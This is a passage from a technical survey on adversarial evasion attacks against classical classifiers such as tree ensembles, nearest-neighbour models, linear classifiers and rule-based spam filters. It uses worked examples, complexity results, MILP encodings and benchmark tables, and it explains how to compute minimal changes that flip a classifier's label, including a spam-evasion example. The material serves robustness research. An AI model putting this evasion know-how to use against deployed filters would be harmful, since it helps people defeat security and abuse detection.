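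*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a shorter DNF that covers only the nearest inputs with a different label. Its example classifier outputs 1 if (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃, and 0 otherwise. For the input 100, the nearest inputs with a different output are 110 and 101. Leaving out the values they share with 100 gives the formula x₂ OR x₃, which lists the two smallest attacks. This formula does not describe the classifier, because the input 010 satisfies it but still gets a 0. Turning on feature 2 changes the output only when feature 1 is on.

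Ignatiev and colleagues therefore also compute explanations that list which features to change and which to keep. In the example, one explanation is to turn on feature 2 and keep feature 1 on; feature 3 can then take either value. This corresponds to (x₁ AND x₂), a term of the complete DNF. Their method first finds a minimal change that alters the label, then looks for a minimal set of features in the changed input whose values guarantee the new label. This produces a valid term without listing all the others, and they found it practical in experiments with boosted trees and neural networks.

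### Terms as boxes and polyhedra

If features can take any numerical value, a literal compares one feature with a threshold. In *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025) use literals of the form x ≤ b and x > b. They turn each path through a decision tree into a term by joining the conditions along it with AND. The inputs that satisfy such a term form a box, with one interval for each feature.

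Suppose a path that ends in "not spam" requires more than 200 words and at most two links. An email with 150 words and five links violates both conditions, so the attacker must change two features to reach the box. The L0 distance is therefore 2, even though the attacker has to add 51 words and remove three links. Any feature already inside its interval can stay unchanged.

Other classifiers have regions with slanted sides. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest training example, so the region around each of n examples is a polyhedron with up to n − 1 sides. If the k nearest examples vote, Yang and colleagues count one region for each set of k examples. With 1,000 examples and k = 3, there are about 166 million regions, each with up to 2,991 linear conditions.

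A slanted side depends on several features at once, so counting violated conditions no longer gives the number of features that must change to reach the region. Yang and colleagues instead find the closest point in each polyhedron by solving a convex program, which is fast for measures such as the Euclidean distance. The L0 distance, which counts the changed features, is not convex, and minimizing it is NP-hard in general even for a single polyhedron.

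### A spam filter attacked in both directions

Making a DNF true requires satisfying just one term, but making it false requires breaking all of them. Suppose a spam filter flags an email that contains any of these pairs of words:

- "prize" and "click";
- "prize" and "free";
- "casino" and "bonus".

In the first case, someone wants the filter to block a rival's newsletter and can add words to the newsletter, which contains "prize" but none of the other words. Completing either of the first two rules takes one more word and the third takes two, so adding "click" or "free" is enough.

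Now consider a spammer whose email contains all five words and who can only delete. The email passes if

(NOT prize OR NOT click) AND (NOT prize OR NOT free) AND (NOT casino OR NOT bonus).

This is a CNF formula with one clause for each rule. To turn it into a list of attacks, we can pick one word to delete from each rule, which gives eight combinations. Many are redundant. Deleting "prize", "free" and "casino", for example, works, but so does deleting only "prize" and "casino". Four combinations remain after removing the redundant ones:

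- {prize, casino}
- {prize, bonus}
- {click, free, casino}
- {click, free, bonus}

Each of these is a minimal attack set, meaning it stops working if the spammer restores any one of the deleted words. Only the first two are smallest attacks.

The spammer's task is an example of the minimum hitting set problem, which is to find the smallest set that shares at least one element with every set in a given collection. If every rule has two words, this is the vertex cover problem from the previous section, with words as vertices and rules as edges, so the general problem is NP-hard too. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) points out that, in practice, minimum hitting sets can often be found with solvers for integer programs or for MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible.

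Since the rules contain no negation, the spammer can always succeed by deleting every word, and only has to find the fewest deletions that work. Negation makes the problem harder. If another rule flags emails that mention "free" but not "prize", deleting "prize" may stop two rules from matching but trigger a third. With enough rules of this kind, even deciding whether any attack exists is NP-hard.

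### Attacks and reasons for a label

A sufficient reason for a label is a set of features whose current values guarantee that label, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature from it would break the guarantee. For the email with all five words, the minimal sufficient reasons for the label "spam" are the three rules.

| Minimal sufficient reasons | Minimal attack sets |
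|---|---|
| prize, click | prize, casino |
| prize, free | prize, bonus |
| casino, bonus | click, free, casino |
| | click, free, bonus |

Every set on the left shares a word with every set on the right. More precisely, the sets in each column are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the other column. This relationship holds for every classifier, not just for lists of rules.

To see why, suppose that a sufficient reason R and an adversarial subset S had no feature in common. The attacker could then flip S without changing R, and the label would change even though fixing R guarantees that it stays the same. So every adversarial subset hits every sufficient reason. Conversely, if a set R hits every adversarial subset, no change outside R can alter the label, so R is a sufficient reason. And if a set S hits every sufficient reason, the features outside S contain no sufficient reason, so some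 change within S must alter the label.

This argument requires "minimal" to mean that no smaller subset of the attack works. In the spam filter, it is enough to check the effect of restoring each word individually, because restoring more words can only make the email look more like spam. In other classifiers, two flips can cancel each other, so an attack on three features may fail if any one flip is undone, even though one of the three flips would have worked by itself.

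Researchers who study how to explain classifiers call minimal sufficient reasons "abductive explanations" and minimal attack sets "contrastive explanations". *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) traces the relationship between them to Reiter's work on diagnosing faulty systems.

The duality can bound the size of the smallest attack without a complete list of sufficient reasons or attacks. A few sufficient reasons can give a lower bound, and any successful attack gives an upper bound. For example, the rules {prize, click} and {casino, bonus} have no word in common, so any attack must delete at least two words. Deleting "prize" and "casino" works, so two is the minimum.

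This suggests a way to search for the smallest attack:

1. Find the smallest set of features that hits every sufficient reason found so far.
2. Check whether any change within that set alters the label. If so, it is a smallest attack.
3. If not, the features outside the set contain a new sufficient reason. Add it to the list and repeat.

Suppose the spammer starts with only the reason {prize, click} and tries deleting "prize". The email is still flagged, and the remaining words contain the reason {casino, bonus}. One smallest set that hits both reasons is {prize, casino}, which works without the spammer ever needing the second rule. But for a general classifier, the second step can itself be NP-hard, and the list of reasons can become very long.

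*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* describes the reverse approach, which collects attacks and uses their minimum hitting set to find the smallest sufficient reason. This is often faster than searching for the reason directly. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) describes small changes that let MARCO, an existing algorithm, list both attacks and sufficient reasons.

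Finding the smallest sufficient reason can be hard even with a complete list of attacks. Barceló and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard for a single decision tree, although finding the smallest attack takes only linear time. A construction by Capdevielle and Cifuentes helps explain the difference. Given any collection of sets of features, they build a decision tree and start from an input with every feature on. The tree changes the label only when the features turned off are exactly those in one of the sets. The smallest attack is therefore the smallest set in the collection, while the smallest sufficient reason is a minimum hitting set for the whole collection.

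### How long the list can become

A decision tree with L leaves needs at most L terms, because each leaf corresponds to one path. Three of the six leaves in tree A of the four-feature example give 3 points. Their paths are (x₁ AND x₂), (x₁ AND NOT x₂ AND x₃) and (NOT x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃). Dropping the two unnecessary NOT conditions gives the DNF from the start of this section.

In an ensemble, each combination of leaves, one from every tree, can define a different region. Tree A has six leaves and tree B has two, so there are 6 × 2 = 12 combinations. Six of these evade the classifier, and they simplify to the same three terms. With T trees of L leaves each, there can be Lᵀ combinations. Ten trees with 16 leaves each give 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹². Checking them all at a million per second would take almost 13 days, and each additional 16-leaf tree would multiply the time by 16.

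The true number of regions can be much smaller, because some combinations of paths contradict each other. For example, no email can satisfy a path in one tree that requires more than 200 words and a path in another that requires fewer than 100. With n binary features, there are at most 2ⁿ regions, however many trees the ensemble has. But since the attack problem is NP-hard for tree ensembles, we should not expect to avoid exponential growth in every case.

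Shortening the list afterwards does not solve the problem. As Ignatiev and colleagues note, finding the smallest equivalent DNF is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, so it is probably harder than finding the smallest attack. Shortening also requires a DNF to start with, so it saves none of the work of finding the terms.

A long DNF doesn't mean that the classifier is hard to attack. Suppose a classifier with 20 binary features passes an input if at least 10 of them have changed from their starting values. The DNF needs 184,756 minimal terms, one for each set of 10 features. None is redundant, because an input with only the 10 changes in one term satisfies no other term. Yet this classifier is linear with equal weights, so sorting solves the problem immediately, and any 10 flips are a smallest attack.

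Spam rules can also produce a long list of attacks for an easy problem. If a filter has 20 rules, each with two words that appear in no other rule, the flagged emails have a DNF with only 20 terms. A spammer whose email contains all 40 words must delete one word from each rule, which gives 2²⁰ (over a million) minimal attack sets. Each set has 20 words, and finding one requires no search. The length of the DNF for successful attacks therefore measures the work of listing them all, which can be far greater than the work of finding a smallest one.

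### Sharing work in circuits and decision diagrams

Many terms in a long DNF share parts, which other representations store only once. The binary decision diagrams from the previous section do this by merging branches. For the classifier that requires 10 changes out of 20, a diagram can test the features in order and merge all paths that have found the same number of changes so far, regardless of which features were changed. The diagram needs only 110 tests, one for each combination of position and count at which the outcome is still undecided.

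Working upward from the leaves then finds the smallest attack in 110 steps. At a test the input can reach after j changes, the attacker needs 10 − j more, so the value at the top is 10. Each path to a passing leaf is still a term, but the calculation handles each part that paths share only once.

The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order of the tests. For the filter with 20 separate two-word rules, a diagram that tests the two words of each rule together needs 40 tests. If it tests the first word of every rule before any of the second words, it must distinguish 2²⁰ cases halfway through, because each combination of first words leaves a different set of second words that would trigger the filter. The diagram then has more than a million nodes, although the rules form a DNF with only 20 terms.

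Several researchers have compiled neural networks into similar structures. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) computes the size of the smallest attack by compiling the network into a suitable circuit. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) compares two image classifiers with similar accuracies, whose circuits had 3,653 and 440 edges. An attacker allowed to flip 13 pixels could change the decision of the network with the smaller circuit on any image.

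*BDD4BNN* (2021) translates binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are mostly limited to two values, into binary decision diagrams that preserve their behaviour exactly. It can therefore count how many inputs within a given L0 distance receive each label, and find the largest distance within which the network remains robust. We learn much less about how common adversarial inputs are from an attack that finds one of them.

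Counting votes in a random forest causes the same difficulty as counting changed features. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, address this with a sorting network. Its basic component takes two conditions and outputs their OR and their AND. Connected in the right way, these components sort all the true values to the front, so the k-th output is true exactly when at least k inputs are true. In the example with 20 features, padding the inputs to 32 with conditions that are always false gives a standard network of 191 components, compared with 184,756 terms in the DNF.

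Every random forest has a reasonably small circuit of this kind, including the forests that encode 3-SAT, so a small circuit does not by itself make the smallest attack easy to find. Ji and Darwiche therefore convert their circuits into decision graphs with a more restrictive structure, from which they can compute the smallest number of changes and list all the shortest attacks. This conversion can require a lot of computation. They acknowledge that methods based on logic solvers can handle forests with more trees, though those methods usually compute one explanation at a time.

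Like merging an ensemble into a single tree, compilation cannot run in polynomial time for every ensemble unless P = NP. Marques-Silva considers it a major drawback that compilation can handle only models of limited size and complexity. It is most attractive for a small model that someone wants to analyse for many inputs, because the model has to be compiled only once.

### When a DNF becomes an approximation

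A complete DNF is satisfied by exactly the inputs that evade the classifier, so it is neither a relaxation nor a restriction of the evasion condition. The term that can be satisfied with the smallest change to the input therefore gives a smallest attack, and if every term requires a larger change than the budget allows, no attack within the budget exists. The DNF becomes an approximation only if we leave out some terms or replace the regions with a larger convex set.

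Leaving out terms gives a restriction. In the four-feature example, an attacker who keeps only (x₁ AND x₂) needs two flips from 0010, although one would be enough.

One relaxation replaces the regions with their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all. The inputs 1100 and 1010 both evade the classifier, so the hull also contains the point halfway between them, (1, ½, ½, 0). This point satisfies none of the three terms and corresponds to no real set of flips. The hull still contains every real attack, so the lowest cost within it cannot exceed the true minimum.

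## Searching only some of the regions

The exact method searches every region. When a classifier has too many regions for that, an attacker can search a few promising ones. One attack published in 2020 searches near training examples that have a different label. Another from the same year starts from a known attack and moves from region to region.

### One convex program per region

For a classifier with polyhedral regions, the exact region-based attack of Yang and colleagues finds the point closest to the input in each region with a different label. The closest of these points is the best possible attack.

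Suppose the attacker wants to keep the largest change to any feature as small as possible. Let x be the original input and z the altered one. For each polyhedron, the attack solves a linear program:

minimize t, subject to z lying in the polyhedron and −t ≤ zⱼ − xⱼ ≤ t for every feature j.

With d features and a polyhedron with m sides, this program has d + 1 variables and m + 2d conditions. A similar linear program minimizes the sum of the changes, and a quadratic program minimizes the Euclidean distance. Each program can be solved in polynomial time, so the total running time depends mainly on the number of polyhedra.

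| Classifier | Maximum number of regions | Maximum conditions per region |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, n training examples | n | n − 1 |
| Vote among k nearest neighbours | n choose k | k(n − k) |
| One decision tree with L leaves and depth D | L | D |
| Ensemble of T such trees | Lᵀ | DT |

The exact attack is fast for a single nearest neighbour or a single tree, but it scales poorly when several neighbours vote and is infeasible for large forests. Yang and colleagues found that in forests trained on real data, most combinations of leaves have contradictory conditions that no input can satisfy, but the exact attack still has to rule them out.

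### Starting from nearby training examples

The approximate version finds the differently labelled training examples closest to the input and solves the convex program only for the regions that contain them. Yang and colleagues used 50 training examples for three-nearest-neighbour classifiers and 100 for random forests. The method is a restriction, although they call it a relaxation, so the distance it finds can be above the true minimum but never below it.

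Yang and colleagues argue that the attack must succeed because each region it searches contains a training example whose label differs from the input's. But a classifier can mislabel its own training examples, and the region around such an example may have the same label as the input, so the attacker should run the classifier on the result before relying on it.

How much the restriction loses depends on the classifier. With a single nearest neighbour, every region contains a training example, so the attack skips only the regions around distant examples. The triangle inequality shows which regions it can safely skip. If the nearest training example is at distance a from the input and another is at distance b, the region around the second is at least (b − a)/2 from the input. Suppose the nearest example is at distance 1 and the attack has found an adversarial input at distance 2. It can ignore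 every training example more than 5 away, and if it finds nothing closer in the regions around the others, 2 is the minimum distance.

There is no such guarantee for tree ensembles. Ten trees with 16 leaves each can have about a trillion regions, but 60,000 training examples lie in at most 60,000 of them. The nearest region with a different label may contain no training example, in which case the attack cannot find it even if it uses every example.

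Yang and colleagues compared their attacks with earlier ones on nine datasets, using 100 correctly classified inputs for each classifier. They scaled the features to lie between 0 and 1 and reduced images to 25 features. For four of the datasets, the table gives the average size of the largest change to any feature, where a smaller number means a stronger attack. The best earlier attack is listed first and the region-based attack second.

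| Dataset | One neighbour (exact) | Three neighbours (approximate) | One tree (exact) | Random forest (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 0.336 / 0.151 | 0.391 / 0.278 | 0.139 / 0.070 | 0.364 / 0.446 |
| Diabetes | 0.074 / 0.035 | 0.130 / 0.078 | 0.133 / 0.085 | 0.181 / 0.184 |
| Forest cover type | 0.130 / 0.066 | 0.200 / 0.108 | 0.083 / 0.051 | 0.233 / 0.214 |
| Digits, 1 against 7 | 0.161 / 0.070 | 0.221 / 0.097 | 0.171 / 0.123 | 0.250 / 0.250 |

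For nearest neighbours and single trees, the region-based attacks did better than every earlier attack on all nine datasets. With one neighbour, the approximate version was almost as good as the exact one, and its averages were at most 0.003 higher.

For random forests, the approximate attack did better on five datasets, a black-box attack that only queries the classifier did better on three, and the two tied on one. On the Australian credit data, the black-box results show that the true minimum averages at most 0.364. Using the approximate attack's 0.446 as a measure of robustness would therefore overestimate it by more than a fifth.

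### Moving one leaf at a time

*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) searches the regions of an ensemble without using training data. The leaves that an input reaches, one in each tree, form its leaf tuple. A tuple is valid if some input reaches all its leaves. Each leaf corresponds to a box, so a tuple is valid whenever every two of its boxes overlap.

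The attack starts from an input that already evades the classifier. To find one, it adds random noise to the original input until the label changes, then moves the result back towards the original as far as it can. The neighbours of a tuple are the valid tuples that differ from it in exactly one leaf. The attack then repeats three steps:

1. Find the trees whose current leaves prevent the altered input from moving closer to the original.
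2. For each of these trees, list the other leaves whose boxes overlap with the current boxes of all the remaining trees.
3. Among the resulting tuples that still evade the classifier, move to the one closest to the original input. Stop if none is closer than the current tuple.

Checking a neighbour takes little computation because only one leaf value in the score changes. On images of handwritten digits, where 400 trees were relevant to each attack, the search examined about 368 neighbours per step and stopped after about 159 steps on average.

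In the four-feature example, suppose the attacker starts from 0000 and knows that flipping all four features works. The altered input reaches the leaf of tree A for "1 and 2 on", worth 3 points, and the leaf of tree B for "4 on", worth 1 point. Neither leaf depends on feature 3, so the attacker can restore it immediately, leaving {1, 2, 4}. This tuple has six neighbours:

| Tree changed | Conditions at the new leaf | Total flips | Points | Evades? |
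|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 off | 2 | 3 | yes |
| A | 1 on, 2 off, 3 on | 3 | 4 | yes |
| A | 1 off, 2 on, 3 on | 3 | 4 | yes |
| A | 1 on, 2 off, 3 off | 2 | 1 | no |
| A | 1 off, 2 on, 3 off | 2 | 1 | no |
| A | 1 off, 2 off | 1 | 1 | no |

The attack changes the leaf in tree B, which gives {1, 2}. No neighbour of the new tuple evades the classifier with fewer than two flips, so the search stops. In this case, the attack it has found is as small as possible.

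The search can also stop too early. Suppose another classifier has these two trees, and an attacker starting from 000 needs 2 points:

```
Tree C                          Tree D
feature 1 on?                   feature 2 on?
  yes: 1                          yes: 1
  no:  feature 3 on?              no:  feature 3 on?
         yes: 1                          yes: 1
         no:  0                          no:  0
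```

Flipping feature 3 alone is enough, but a search that starts from {1, 2} misses this. Changing the leaf in tree C leads to {2, 3}, and changing the leaf in tree D leads to {1, 3}. Both still take two flips, so the search stops at {1, 2}. It would have to change both leaves at once to reach {3}. A search that started from {1, 3} would find {3} in one step, which is why it helps to try several starting points. Zhang and colleagues use 20 and also add random noise to the final result in case this leads to a closer attack.

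They prove that the final attack is better than some tuples the search never examined. Some leaves would bring the input closer to the original if the attacker switched only one tree to them, whether or not the result evades the classifier. No valid combination of these leaves gives a closer attack than the final one. The classifier adds the leaf values, so if several leaf changes together still evade it, at least one of them would do so alone, and the search would have made that change instead of stopping. In trees C and D, the guarantee does not cover the leaves for "3 on", because switching only one tree to such a leaf brings the input no closer.

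### How close the leaf-tuple attack comes to the optimum

Zhang and colleagues compared their attack with the approximate region-based attack and with the exact mixed-integer linear program (MILP) of Kantchelian and colleagues. The table shows results for ordinary boosted trees, again as the average size of the largest change to any feature, with the time per input in brackets. The averages cover up to 500 inputs, or 50 for the slowest runs.

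| Dataset | Leaf-tuple attack | Approximate region-based attack | Exact MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.235 (0.001 s) | 0.247 (0.0008 s) | 0.222 (0.013 s) |
| Handwritten digits | 0.029 (0.24 s) | 0.983 (4.1 s) | 0.014 (375 s) |
| Fashion images | 0.028 (0.37 s) | 0.607 (5.6 s) | 0.013 (15 min) |
| Forest cover type | 0.032 (0.04 s) | 0.086 (3.1 s) | 0.028 (10 min) |
| Particle physics | 0.004 (0.04 s) | 0.099 (55 s) | 0.004 (52 min) |

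Across all nine datasets in this comparison, the leaf-tuple attack's average distance was between 1.00 and 2.15 times the minimum. For random forests, it was at most 1.17 times the minimum. The approximate region-based attack did far worse on large ensembles, with an average distance about 70 times the minimum on handwritten digits. We would expect this if the nearest adversarial regions rarely contain training examples.

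The leaf-tuple attack probably works well partly because it changes several features in one step. When Zhang and colleagues tried a version that changes one feature at a time, its average Euclidean distance on the digits was 0.229, compared with 0.108 for the leaf-tuple attack. Even so, changing one leaf at a time often fails to reach the optimum. On the particle physics data, with 300 trees, the final tuple differed from the optimal one in a median of 23 leaves. Zhang and colleagues estimate that reaching the optimum through a series of ever closer attacks would typically require changing up to eight leaves in a single step.

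None of these experiments measured the number of changed features. Both attacks could in principle minimize the L0 distance in a tree ensemble, since the L0 distance to a box is the number of features outside their intervals. Binary features complicate the leaf-tuple attack because all trees that test a given binary feature effectively use the same threshold, so one flip can change the leaf reached in many trees at once. Zhang and colleagues allow several trees to change together when they share a threshold, but they did not test how close this comes to finding the smallest adversarial subset.

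If either method finds no attack, one may still exist in the regions it skipped. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains that an exact MILP can rule out an attack, since none exists if the solver reports that the program has no solution. The paper also notes that generating a single adversarial example this way can take up to an hour.

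### Several linear classifiers at once

Region search also works against a defender who has several linear classifiers and picks one at random. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, assume the attacker knows the classifiers and the probability of each, and can change the input by at most a given Euclidean distance. If each of n classifiers has c possible labels, there are at most cⁿ regions, one for each way the classifiers can label an input. Each region is convex, so a quadratic program finds the smallest change that reaches it. The attacker picks the region within range where the classifiers that give the wrong label have the highest total probability.

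Five classifiers with three labels each require at most 3⁵ = 243 programs, however many features there are. For any fixed number of classifiers, the attack therefore takes polynomial time. With 50 two-label classifiers, the bound grows to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. The actual number of programs can be much smaller if there are few features. With two features, for example, 50 straight lines divide the plane into at most 1,276 regions.

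Perdomo and Singer prove that deciding whether the attacker can make the fooled classifiers' total probability exactly B is NP-complete when the number of classifiers can grow. They reduce from subset sum, as Lowd and Meek did. Each number becomes the probability of one classifier, and each classifier depends only on its own feature. The input lies on every decision boundary, so a tiny change can fool any chosen set of classifiers. Reaching exactly B then means finding numbers that add up to B.

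Finding the most damaging attack is also NP-hard, but the construction does not prove this, because in it the attacker can easily fool every classifier at once. The problem is hard because, when all the boundaries pass through the input, it includes the densest hemisphere problem, which is to find the half of a sphere that contains the most points from a given set.

The hard part is choosing which classifiers to fool. If there are only two labels and features can change by any amount, the inputs that every classifier gets wrong form a single convex region, so solving one convex program determines whether the attacker can fool them all. With binary features, even fooling every classifier is NP-hard, as the vertex cover example showed.

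Perdomo and Singer tested five linear classifiers on 100 images of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They trained each classifier with a random 75 percent of the pixels blanked, so that the classifiers relied on different parts of the image. Searching all the regions produced a change that fooled all five classifiers for 70 images. An attack on the average of the classifiers did so for only 45.

If no single change fools every classifier, the attacker can choose at random among several changes. To find a good mixture, Perdomo and Singer repeat the region search 30 times, each time giving more weight to the classifiers that earlier changes failed to fool. Against this mixture, the most accurate classifier for each image was right 16.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 30 percent against the best single change. When they replaced the exact region search with gradient descent, which is much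 faster for large numbers of classifiers, the most accurate classifier was right 52 percent of the time.

### Enumerating regions in 2025 and 2026

In *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) use regions to measure how common vulnerable inputs are. They look for pairs of boxes with different labels where changing a sensitive attribute, such as gender, can move an input from one box to the other. Other attributes may also change slightly. They search with a solver for logical formulas that include arithmetic. Each time it finds a pair, they add a condition that excludes that pair and run the solver again.

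Zhao and colleagues tested ensembles of 50 trees of depth three, which allow up to 8⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, combinations of leaves. The search may therefore have to stop early, but it still gives valid bounds on the share of the input space that is vulnerable, because it tracks how much of the space it has checked. Suppose it has checked boxes that cover 60 percent of the space and found that vulnerable inputs make up 10 percent of the whole space. The unchecked 40 percent could be entirely vulnerable or not vulnerable at all, so the true share is between 10 and 50 percent. They check the largest boxes first to narrow this range quickly. The bounds are of little use for assessing a particular input, because its nearest attack may lie in a small box that the search has not reached.

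In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) estimate how many regions are sensitive to a chosen set of features, meaning that changing only those features can shift the score by more than a given amount. Their tool, XCount, splits the problem into smaller decision diagrams and samples from them. In their experiments, they set it to estimate the number to within 10 percent with at least 90 percent confidence.

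XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 test problems, or about 49 percent. The problems had 10 to 100 trees of depth three to six, with a limit of 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory for each. An exact counting program solved 721, and a single decision diagram for the whole ensemble solved 153. Complete enumeration therefore often remains impractical even for fairly small ensembles. Neither study offers a faster way to find the nearest attack on a given input, so they complement the 2020 attacks rather than replace them.

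Some recent robustness tests do not use the regions at all. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tests random forests and boosted trees on phishing and network intrusion data with three black-box attacks, including HopSkipJump. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, HopSkipJump's average distance was 8.4 times the minimum, compared with 2.1 times for the leaf-tuple attack. If the difference is similar on security data, tests that rely on such attacks could make tree ensembles look much more robust than they are.

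## Integer programs and convex relaxations of disjunctions

The mixed-integer linear program (MILP) of Kantchelian and colleagues can search every region of a tree ensemble without listing them. It describes each tree separately, and a solver chooses the leaves. The solver can also prove that no smaller attack exists.

### Encoding a tree ensemble

The MILP has two main kinds of variables. A predicate variable, which must be 0 or 1, represents the result of a test in the trees. If the features are binary, each feature needs only one predicate variable, however many trees test it. A leaf variable is 1 if the altered input reaches a particular leaf and 0 otherwise.

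In the four-feature example, let p1 to p4 be 1 if the corresponding feature is on after the attack. Tree A has six leaf variables and tree B has two:

```
Tree A                              Tree B
feature 1 on?                       feature 4 on?
  yes: feature 2 on?                  yes: b1 (1 point)
         yes: a1 (3 points)           no:  b2 (0 points)
         no:  feature 3 on?
                yes: a2 (3 points)
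                no:  a3 (0 points)
  no:  feature 2 on?
         yes: feature 3 on?
                yes: a4 (3 points)
                no:  a5 (0 points)
         no:  a6 (0 points)
```

The attacker starts from 0000 and needs 3 points, which gives this program:

```
minimize      p1 + p2 + p3 + p4

one leaf      a1 + a2 + a3 + a4 + a5 + a6 = 1
per tree      b1 + b2 = 1

consistency   p1 = a1 + a2 + a3
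              a1      ≤ p2 ≤ 1 − (a2 + a3)
              a2      ≤ p3 ≤ 1 − a3
              a4 + a5 ≤ p2 ≤ 1 − a6
              a4      ≤ p3 ≤ 1 − a5
              p4 = b1

mislabel      3a1 + 3a2 + 3a4 + b1 ≥ 3

p1 to p4 are 0 or 1; leaf variables lie between 0 and 1
```

The objective is the L0 distance because every feature starts at 0. A feature that starts at 1 would contribute 1 − p instead of p. The consistency constraints allow a leaf on the "yes" side of a test to be active only if the predicate is 1, and a leaf on the "no" side only if the predicate is 0. The root's constraint is an equation because every input passes through the root. The lower tests have inequalities because the input may never reach them.

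Suppose the attacker flips features 1 and 2. Since p1 = 1, the root equation sets a4, a5 and a6 to 0. Since p2 = 1, the next constraint sets a2 and a3 to 0. Only a1 remains, so it must be 1, and the attacker gets 3 points. Whenever the predicate variables are integers, the constraints force the leaf variables to be integers too. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore declare the leaf variables continuous, which gives the solver fewer variables to branch on.

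If a feature can take many values, each threshold gets its own predicate variable. Suppose the trees test whether an email has fewer than 100 words (p) and whether it has fewer than 200 (q). The first implies the second, so the program includes p ≤ q. For an email that starts with 150 words, p = 0 and q = 1, and the feature contributes 1 − q + p to the objective. This is 0 if the length stays between the two thresholds and 1 if it moves below 100 or to 200 or more.

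The same program can describe many kinds of attacker. To make some features count more than others, we can multiply each term of the objective by a weight. To describe an attacker who can only add features, we fix p = 1 for every feature that starts on. If the attacker can flip only a limited number of features, we can maximize the points subject to that limit. Kantchelian and colleagues also show how to handle groups of features in which exactly one must be on, and how to minimize the sum of the changes, the Euclidean distance or the largest single change.

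The program grows linearly with the size of the ensemble. A thousand trees of depth four have at most 15,000 tests and 16,000 leaves, so the program needs at most 31,000 variables to represent them. The same ensemble has up to 16¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰⁴, combinations of leaves. The problem is still NP-hard, so even a program of modest size can take a very long time to solve.

### Branch and bound

Solvers usually handle a MILP by branch and bound. They first let the integer variables take fractional values, which gives a linear program they can solve quickly. Every valid attack is also a feasible solution of this relaxation, so the relaxation's optimum is a lower bound on the size of the smallest attack.

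If the relaxed solution contains fractions, the solver picks a fractional variable, such as p1, and creates two subproblems, with p1 = 0 and p1 = 1. It relaxes and solves both, then keeps splitting. It drops a subproblem that has no solution or whose lower bound is at least the size of the smallest attack found so far. When no subproblems remain, that attack is a smallest one overall.

The relaxed program for the four-feature example has this optimal solution:

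- a1 = a2 = a4 = 1/3, with the other leaf variables of tree A at 0;
- p1 = 2/3, p2 = 1/3, p3 = 1/3 and p4 = 0.

One-third of the input is now at each of the three winning leaves, which together give the full 3 points. The root equation requires p1 = a1 + a2 = 2/3. Feature 2 appears in two separate tests, which only require p2 ≥ a1 and p2 ≥ a4 + a5, so p2 = 1/3 satisfies both. The same holds for feature 3. The total is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3 flips.

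No fractional solution costs less. Averaging the constraints on features 2 and 3 with weights of 1/3 and 2/3 gives

- p1 ≥ a1 + a2
- p2 ≥ (1/3)a1 + (2/3)a4
- p3 ≥ (1/3)a2 + (2/3)a4

These add up to p1 + p2 + p3 ≥ (4/3)(a1 + a2 + a4). The mislabel constraint requires a1 + a2 + a4 ≥ 1 − p4/3, so the total number of flips is at least 4/3 + (5/9)p4, which is smallest when p4 = 0.

An attack flips a whole number of features, so a lower bound of 4/3 means that every attack must flip at least two. The attack {1, 2} flips two, so a solver that has found it can stop without branching.

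A small change to the program makes branching necessary. Real inputs earn 0, 1, 3 or 4 points, so requiring at least 2 points permits exactly the same attacks as requiring 3. But it permits more fractional solutions, and the lower bound drops to 8/9. This rounds up to only 1, so the solver has to split the problem:

| Subproblem | An optimal fractional solution (p1, p2, p3, p4) | Lower bound | Rounded up |
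|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | (4/9, 2/9, 2/9, 0) | 8/9 | 1 |
| p1 = 0 | (0, 2/3, 2/3, 0) | 4/3 | 2 |
| p1 = 1 | (1, 2/3, 0, 0) | 5/3 | 2 |

Every attack in either half needs at least two flips, so the proof now takes three linear programs instead of one. In a large ensemble, a weak relaxation can add an enormous number of subproblems.

Combining constraints also makes the program tighter. Only one leaf of tree A can be active, so the two constraints on feature 2 combine into p2 ≥ a1 + a4 + a5. Similarly, p3 ≥ a2 + a4. With the original threshold of 3 points, these constraints raise the lower bound from 4/3 to 2, the true minimum.

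A solver that runs out of time still gives both upper and lower bounds on the minimum attack size, whereas a heuristic attack gives only an upper bound. The size of the solver's best attack is the upper bound, and the smallest lower bound among the unfinished subproblems is the lower bound. For example, if the best attack changes 12 pixels and the lower bound is 7, the smallest attack changes between 7 and 12 pixels.

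### Tests on images of 2 and 6

Kantchelian and colleagues tested their MILP on classifiers that distinguish the handwritten digits 2 and 6. They chose 100 test images, each with 784 grey-scale pixels, that all their classifiers labelled correctly. The tree ensembles were a boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth four and a random forest with 80 trees of depth up to 22. Their error rates were 0.25 and 0.20 percent, respectively.

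The commercial solver Gurobi found optimal attacks on both ensembles for all four measures of distance. Despite their high accuracy on ordinary images, the ensembles were the easiest classifiers to evade under every measure. The changes needed were tiny when measured by their sum or by Euclidean distance.

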